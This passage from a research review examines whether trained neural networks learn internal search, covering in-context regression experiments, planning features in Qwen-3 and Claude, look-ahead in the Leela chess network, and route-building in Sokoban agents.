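With a noise variance of 0.25, as in the experiment, that is 9.9 / 5.25, or about 1.89. The estimate is slightly low because the formula pulls it towards zero to allow for noise. A memorizer that had seen only the numbers 1 and 2.5 in training would give 99.9% of the weight to 2.5, because it fits far better than 1. For an input of 3, where the true answer is 6, ridge regression would predict 5.7 and the memorizer 7.5.

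The main network in the study was an eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 hidden lists, its predictions matched the memorizing strategy, and it did poorly on new tasks. As the number of lists increased beyond that, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, even though a memorizer would have done better on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues then trained the networks for longer on the same lists. With up to about 16,000 lists, the extra training made them more like the memorizer. From about 33,000 lists upwards, it made them more like ridge regression, on both new and old tasks. The researchers placed a threshold between about 16,000 and 33,000 lists.

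The threshold is strong evidence that varied tasks select for something general. At 33,000 lists, the network still saw each one about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorize. It also did better than a version of the memorizer that blurred each stored list by the amount that worked best on new tasks, which suggests that it wasn't simply memorizing imprecisely.

The number of tasks needed was small compared with the number possible. When Raventós and colleagues increased the length of the hidden lists from eight to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose from about 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then 66,000. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, so a network that stored lists would need exponentially more of them to cover them all. In terms of the revised toy model, the tasks shared nearly all their structure, and the network learned it from a tiny fraction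 of them.

The 2019 critic predicted that a larger version of a network that searched might stop searching. A smaller transformer, with four layers, switched to the general method at between 2,000 and 4,000 lists, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Widening the main network had no effect. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. Within limits, more capacity favours stored answers and a penalty on weights favours the general method. This is what Hubinger and colleagues expected of limited capacity, and it also supports the critic's prediction if that prediction is about general methods.

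Applying the threshold to language models would require counting the tasks in their training data. Raventós and colleagues said it was unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure its diversity. The vagueness of N, acknowledged in the 2019 footnote, is therefore still a practical obstacle outside toy problems.

### Longer training brings memorization back

The regression study left open why a network would learn the general method when memorizing would lower its training error. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed that training trades off error against complexity. They trained transformers on the regression task and two others. In one, the network saw coloured balls drawn from one of a set of urns and had to predict the next colour. In the other, it saw a series of labelled items and then had to label a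 noisy version of one of them.

Each task has its own memorizing strategy and general strategy, and those for the urn task are the simplest. The memorizer stores the mix of colours in every urn from training and works out which urns the balls probably came from. The general strategy counts colours. If four of ten balls were red and there are eight possible colours, it gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 28%. Adding one to each colour's count stops it from ruling out colours that have not come up yet.

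In all three settings, networks moved between the two strategies in the same way. More tasks pushed them towards the general strategy. For intermediate numbers of tasks, networks started close to the general strategy and became memorizers as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues described the balance with a formula. With N for the number of tasks, as before, and T for the amount of training, the log odds that a network behaves like the memorizer are

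γ × T^(1 − α) × ΔL(N) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The first term is evidence for the memorizer. ΔL is how much lower the memorizer's error is than the general strategy's on the training tasks, and its weight increases with training, though less than proportionally. The second term counts against the memorizer. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. K_M grows with N because the memorizer has to store every task. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

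Early in training, the second term dominates and the simpler strategy wins. As evidence accumulates, the memorizer's lower error outweighs its complexity. With only these three constants fitted across 11 training runs, the formula explained about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in regression and matched their predictions 92% of the time in classification. Setting the formula to zero gives the time at which a network switches back to memorizing. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple that time. In the experiments, the time grew faster than the number of tasks, and it might become infinite once there are so many tasks that the two strategies give nearly the same answers.

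These results partly contradict the regression study. Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general method, and their small networks did not reverse direction even with four times the usual training. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. Both could be right about their own networks. But if the drift is general, the threshold is only the number of tasks above which nobody trained a network long enough to see it drift towards memorizing.

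The formula is the best evidence so far for the 2019 argument that training can favour a short description over a long one that performs better. It shows this preference in transformers trained on sequences, not only in small networks with 128 possible inputs. The evidence is partly circular because the researchers built a preference for simplicity into the formula, although they found that the fit got worse without it. They also assumed a simple relationship between a strategy's compressed size and the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer, which they called a crucial limitation. The compression argument has the same problem in relating program length to weights.

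The results fit poorly with Hubinger's 2021 suggestion that more training makes search more likely by selecting simpler solutions. In these networks, longer training led to the more complex strategy. Hubinger's reasoning was about solutions that fit the training data equally well, though, and here the memorizer fits better. The toy model matches the results better, since in it any extra training goes into tuning when the number of instances is fixed. Larger networks also memorized more. As the researchers widened one part of the transformer, the complexity penalty that best fitted the network's behaviour fell exponentially.

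The threshold might have a cause other than a shortage of room in the weights. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, studied a small transformer on an artificial task. They concluded that the part that memorizes and the part that generalizes develop largely independently, and that the threshold depends on how memorization scales with the number of tasks. In their explanation, the outcome depends on which part develops faster, and more tasks slow the memorizing part down. This would also explain why networks trained near the threshold tended to end up with one strategy or the other instead of a mixture. The explanation is closer to the toy model than to the compression argument, because it depends on how long it takes to learn many separate answers and not on how much space they occupy.

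### Whether the general method is a search

Varied tasks selected for a general method in these experiments, but the method need not be a search. Counting colours does not involve considering alternatives. Ridge regression on eight hidden numbers amounts to solving eight simultaneous equations, which Gauss-Jordan elimination does directly. Elimination may be a search in Wentworth's broad sense, but not in Vendrov's sense or the 2019 paper's.

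The memorizing strategy looks more like a search. It goes through a list of stored candidates, scores each against the examples, and favours those that score well. With 16,000 hidden lists, it makes 16,000 comparisons for each prediction. If the networks really computed their answers this way, adding tasks moved them from comparing candidates to calculating an answer directly, the reverse of what the variety argument implies.

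These tasks were bound to favour a direct method to some extent, because the researchers chose problems with known formulas to tell the strategies apart. The experiments therefore don't show what varied training produces when no formula exists, as in the hash game with random starts or a maze where only the shortest route counts.

The networks' outputs also don't show how they compute a ridge estimate. The estimate minimises the squared errors on the examples plus a penalty on its own size, so gradient descent can find it too. In the example with one hidden number, starting at zero with a step size of 0.1, three steps of gradient descent give 1.98, 1.881 and 1.886. The formula gives 1.886. A network that carried out those steps across its layers would be performing optimization by the 2019 definition, while a network that solved the equations would not, though their predictions would be practically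 identical. Raventós and colleagues did not study the mechanism. They noted that other researchers had worked out weights with which a transformer would perform gradient descent on such problems, but that more experiments were needed to establish whether trained transformers match those designs.

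## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can now look for search in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. The newest results, from 2026, partly support each side. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that a language model with 14 billion weights can choose a noun before writing the article that precedes it, but seldom plans further ahead. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models playing four-in-a-row choose their moves mainly by shallow search. The clearest cases of learned search are older and come from much smaller networks that play a single puzzle game.

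### Three tests for search

To look for a future step in a trained network's activations, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from those activations what the network will do later. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using the move-proposing network of Leela Chess Zero. They trained a probe on puzzles with one best line of play to predict where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. It was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

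A successful probe doesn't prove that a network plans. The probe may be working out the answer itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this doubt about a well-known experiment on the board game Othello. The information may also be present without affecting what the network does. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning.

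A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour follows. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. They used 200 levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then altered the activations to encode "never step here" along the short route and a turn towards the long one at its start. When they changed the last of the network's three layers, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time. With changes of similar size in random directions, it did so 27.8% of the time.

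The third test gives a network extra computation. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, made trained Sokoban agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, giving their networks more time to process an unchanged board. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. A lookup table wouldn't improve with extra time, but a network might do so by applying a heuristic repeatedly rather than by searching. None of these tests alone shows that a network compares several candidates, as the 2019 definition requires.

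### Words chosen in advance

The 2020 discussion of GPT-3 left open whether a model looks ahead to the noun when it chooses between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen answered a version of this question for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

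Hanna and Ameisen then separated the models' activations into features, each of which responds to roughly one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the model wrote "an" less reliably. Multiplying the features by five in cases where a model had failed greatly improved performance, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", the article the models tend to write anyway.

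One possible explanation was that "accountant" and "an" have similar representations, so activating one directly promotes the other. The researchers tested this by changing the noun's features while freezing the rest of the network. The effect on the article became much weaker, so the noun acts largely through intermediate features that promote one article or the other. The network therefore looks ahead in a way that affects its behaviour, but the experiments only show one noun determining the article and don't show the network comparing nouns.

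In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, identifies potential rhyming words before it begins a line, and that these words shape the whole line. After a first line about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found a feature for "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme. By changing such features, they changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

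Having several possible rhymes available is closer to search than having one noun. But the result doesn't show that the model drafts a line for each rhyme and scores the drafts, as beam search would. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the result as some evidence that the model tries out alternatives, in a limited way, before acting.

Hanna and Ameisen found a simpler method in Qwen-3. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the largest model completed the couplet with a true rhyme about 60% of the time. It began the second line with little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that respond to the end of a line of poetry became active, and the model then retrieved the required sound from the first line. When they replaced the stored sound with another, the larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they suited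 the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

The training method may partly explain why planning was so limited. In ordinary next-word training, a model always sees the correct preceding words, so even if it fails to prepare for "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output would create more pressure to plan, because the model would have to continue from the words it had already chosen.

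Two other papers from 2026 tested open models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reports an independent replication of the rhyme-planning result. *Where's the Plan?* distinguishes activations that are merely compatible with planning, which a probe can detect, from those that affect the output when researchers change them. Strong probe evidence didn't guarantee that changing the activations would affect the output. Whether it did depended on the model's size and architecture.

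Language models train on far more varied material than game-playing networks, so by the variety argument they should contain a general search procedure. Hanna and Ameisen found piecemeal planning abilities, with different mechanisms for choosing articles ("a" or "an") and writing couplets. They think a model first learns to plan on tasks that are common and important for its training score. At least for models of up to 14 billion weights, this fits poorly with Wentworth's expectation that compactness and variety favour a few general components.

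There is better evidence that models compare options when they reason in writing, which allows more repeated computation. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* reconstructs the moves and replies that language models considered in writing while playing four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people, whose expertise rests mainly on deeper search. Search depth explained no further difference in the models' performance once the number of options they considered was taken into account. Removing selected paragraphs of the reasoning also showed that a model's choice of move depended mainly on the parts with shallow search.

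### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined is a transformer with 109 million weights and 15 layers. They removed the tree search that normally guides Leela's play, so the network had to choose a move in one pass. To find positions where simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough, they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not.

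The researchers used activation patching to find which activations mattered. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position, for instance by adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on both. They then copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square at a time. If copying a square's activations made the correct move much less likely, the original activations there held information the network needed.

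The landing square of the player's second move was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

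Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carries information from the second move's landing square back to the first move's. They set one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5, which would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

These results are good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, which they said might be called search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined the same family of networks and reported evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. Cruz also found that it could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with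 the position.

Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer of Jenner and colleagues' network into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, since future moves could be read from the activations and affected the output, but later layers favoured safer play. When the researchers steered the network away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

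Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece. Leela also outputs an estimate of the game's result, and in 97% of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network therefore didn't act here like a search that ranks moves by its own estimate of the result. A learned preference for quiet moves overrode the look-ahead, much as Hobbhahn and Peigné's account of search mixed with heuristics would suggest.

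The network trained on an enormous variety of chess positions but on no other game. Its 15 layers have separate weights, so it developed look-ahead without repeating the same computation. This counts against the idea that a transformer can't look ahead in a single pass. Nobody in these studies tested the mechanism outside chess, and it may be fairly specialised even within chess. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker on puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

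### Search inside Sokoban agents

The first evidence from Sokoban came in January 2019, before the dispute, when Guez and colleagues reported on a network with no built-in planning. They trained it to play the game by reinforcement learning, without a simulator it could consult. The network had three layers, which it ran three times before each move, and a memory laid out like the board. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of test levels it hadn't seen, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network and 84% for an agent with built-in machinery for imagining future moves.

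Bush and colleagues investigated how such an agent does this. They defined planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them. For each square of an 8 by 8 board, their probes used only the 32 activations stored for that square to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

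The network built these routes as it computed, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets and working on several at once. In some levels it began with an obvious route that an obstacle made infeasible, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when the probes could first read its plans reliably. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples that look like evaluation.

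Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the procedure in the weights of a network with the same design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the whole board, and 59 of them hold parts of routes. A high value at a square in one of these channels might mean "push a box right from here". When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To check whether the number of channels explained the difference, they also erased 37 route channels chosen at random, which reduced the rate by 41.3%.

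The network builds its routes roughly as follows:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets as possible beginnings or ends of a route.
2. On each pass, it extends these pieces by a few squares, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and prefers to continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it, so that an alternative can develop.
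4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route became slightly stronger and the other disappeared. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent. They regard the values in the route channels as a learned measure of how good each action is, because targets raise the values and obstacles lower them. This measure differs from the training reward, which included a small penalty for every step, because the channels didn't register a route's length. The agent prefers short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

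The Sokoban network generates alternative routes and keeps one that reaches the target, which is a reason to call its procedure search. The lack of a length penalty is a weak objection, since the outward maze search described earlier doesn't score lengths either. A better objection is that the network never seems to add up a score for a whole plan. Routes compete square by square, and the objective is spread across the weights that respond to targets and obstacles, so the network has no separate, readable goal.

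The procedure works on Sokoban levels unlike those used in training, within limits. Guez and colleagues trained on levels with four boxes, and their main network's performance fell by only 3.5% when they tested it with seven. The agent that Bush and colleagues examined also formed plans on boards with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues got an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 level, but only after they increased the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, which kept the longer routes stable. Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a similar agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man, but they said that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

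Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000, their main network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller network did 33.5 points worse. With 1,000, the networks solved a smaller share even of their training levels. The 2019 toy model predicts the opposite, because fewer instances should leave more tuning for each. Guez and colleagues suggested that a larger collection gives the agent a natural progression from easier to harder levels, which it needs to earn any rewards. Variety may therefore help an agent discover a good strategy, apart from any effect on how much tuning each level gets.

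Repeated computation helped too, but it wasn't essential. A network with nine different layers, each run once per move, learned more slowly than the network with three layers run three times, but eventually did better on medium-difficulty levels (94% against 91.5%). Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a feedforward network.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that extra thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions, and that most of this benefit appeared in the first 70 million training steps. With further training, the benefit levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The paper speculates that the network learned better heuristics for when to think, which would be a case of amortization.

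### Graphs and sums

A graph is a set of points, some of them linked, and finding a path through one is a simple test of search. The newest result, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), is theoretical. It describes a transformer that performs depth-first search, following one branch at a time, and looks further ahead as it gains layers. With k layers its look-ahead is 1 + 2^(k−3), which is 33 for eight layers and 513 for twelve. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can reach this design if the training data include suitably chosen worked reasoning. This answers part of the reachability objection to learned search, but only for training examples selected for the purpose.

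The choice of training data can also lead a network away from search. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this for graphs whose diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between points, is at most 3^L, so two layers are enough for a diameter of nine. The simplified transformer learned the exact method if most training graphs were within this limit, but graphs beyond it pushed the network towards a crude rule based on how many links each point has. Ordinary transformers also learned the exact method when the researchers kept the training graphs within the limit.

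This complicates the variety argument, since adding graphs too large for the network makes the training data more varied but favours the heuristic, because the network can't carry out the exact method on those graphs. Training selects for a general procedure only if the network has enough computation to benefit from it. The exact method also isn't a search in the 2019 argument's sense, since it amounts to multiplying a table of links by itself and compares no candidates.

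*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that small transformers learned to search when their training data had the right mix of graphs. They worked out which points could be reached from every point in the graph at once, with each layer enlarging these sets. The transformers had more difficulty learning the task on larger graphs, and neither adding weights nor letting the model write out its search step by step solved the problem.

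A network can also learn to tell whether a path exists without tracing one. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on separate chains of points. The paper suggests that a network can summarise a grid by assigning its points positions in a simple space, then use those positions to infer whether a path exists. Separate chains have no such summary. Success on one family of graphs is therefore poor evidence that a network searches, just as following the right-hand wall solves many mazes without search.

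*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than the exact procedures taught in school. It classifies individual units in a model by the rule each one follows, such as promoting answers in a certain range or answers whose digits match a pattern. Suppose a model has to add 147 and 238. One unit might promote every number from 380 to 389, and another every number that ends in 5. Only 385 fits both rules, so the model can give the right answer without carrying a digit.

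This is close to what the critic in the 2019 thread described, since many simple rules together produce a correct answer. It is weaker evidence against search in general, because addition has a direct method that doesn't require comparing candidate answers, and a next-word predictor has little room for a long calculation before its first digit. The arithmetic result is evidence against a broad claim that training finds the shortest program, because the schoolbook method is short and works for numbers of any length.

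### Whether compression produced the search

Training can favour search because it scores higher. In Sokoban, better routes mean more solved levels, so gradient descent could produce a route-finding procedure even if it took more weights than a set of heuristics. The compression argument concerns solutions that perform equally well, so testing it would require a Sokoban network that used heuristics, solved as many levels as the searching network, and took more bits to describe. The studies of Sokoban agents don't include one.

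The engineers also designed the network in a way that makes search compact. These agents apply the same small grid of weights, a 3 by 3 kernel, at every square. For one pair of channels on a 10 by 10 board, the kernel has nine weights, while a layer connecting every square to every square would need 10,000. The main network also applies the same layers three times per move. A rule for extending routes can therefore be stored in few weights, which fits Skalse's point about architecture but doesn't show that learned search would be compact in a network with a different design.

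The version of the chess program Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained to match the move choices of an earlier Leela program running tree search. Any computation that anticipates the consequences of a move helps predict those choices, so the network may have learned to look ahead because it was imitating a search, whether or not looking ahead shortened its description. Guez and colleagues' Sokoban agents were not trained to imitate a search, so they are better evidence that ordinary rewards can be enough for a network to learn to look ahead.

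Results on model size are a problem for both sides of the 2019 debate. In the Qwen-3 family, planning increased with size, contrary to the critic's suspicion that larger networks might search less. Hanna and Ameisen hypothesise that planning takes up a lot of the network, so a model learns it only after running out of simpler ways to improve its score. If they are right, small models use heuristics because these take up less of the network, the opposite of what the compression argument claims. Their evidence covers planning a few words ahead, and the comparison might differ for a task that needs thousands of separate heuristics.

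A direct experiment would vary the networks' capacity, the penalty on their weights or the variety of their tasks, train them all to the same score, and measure how much each one plans. Guez and colleagues came closest by varying both network size and the number of levels, but they measured only how many levels each agent solved. Later studies that examined the internals of such agents didn't repeat that comparison.
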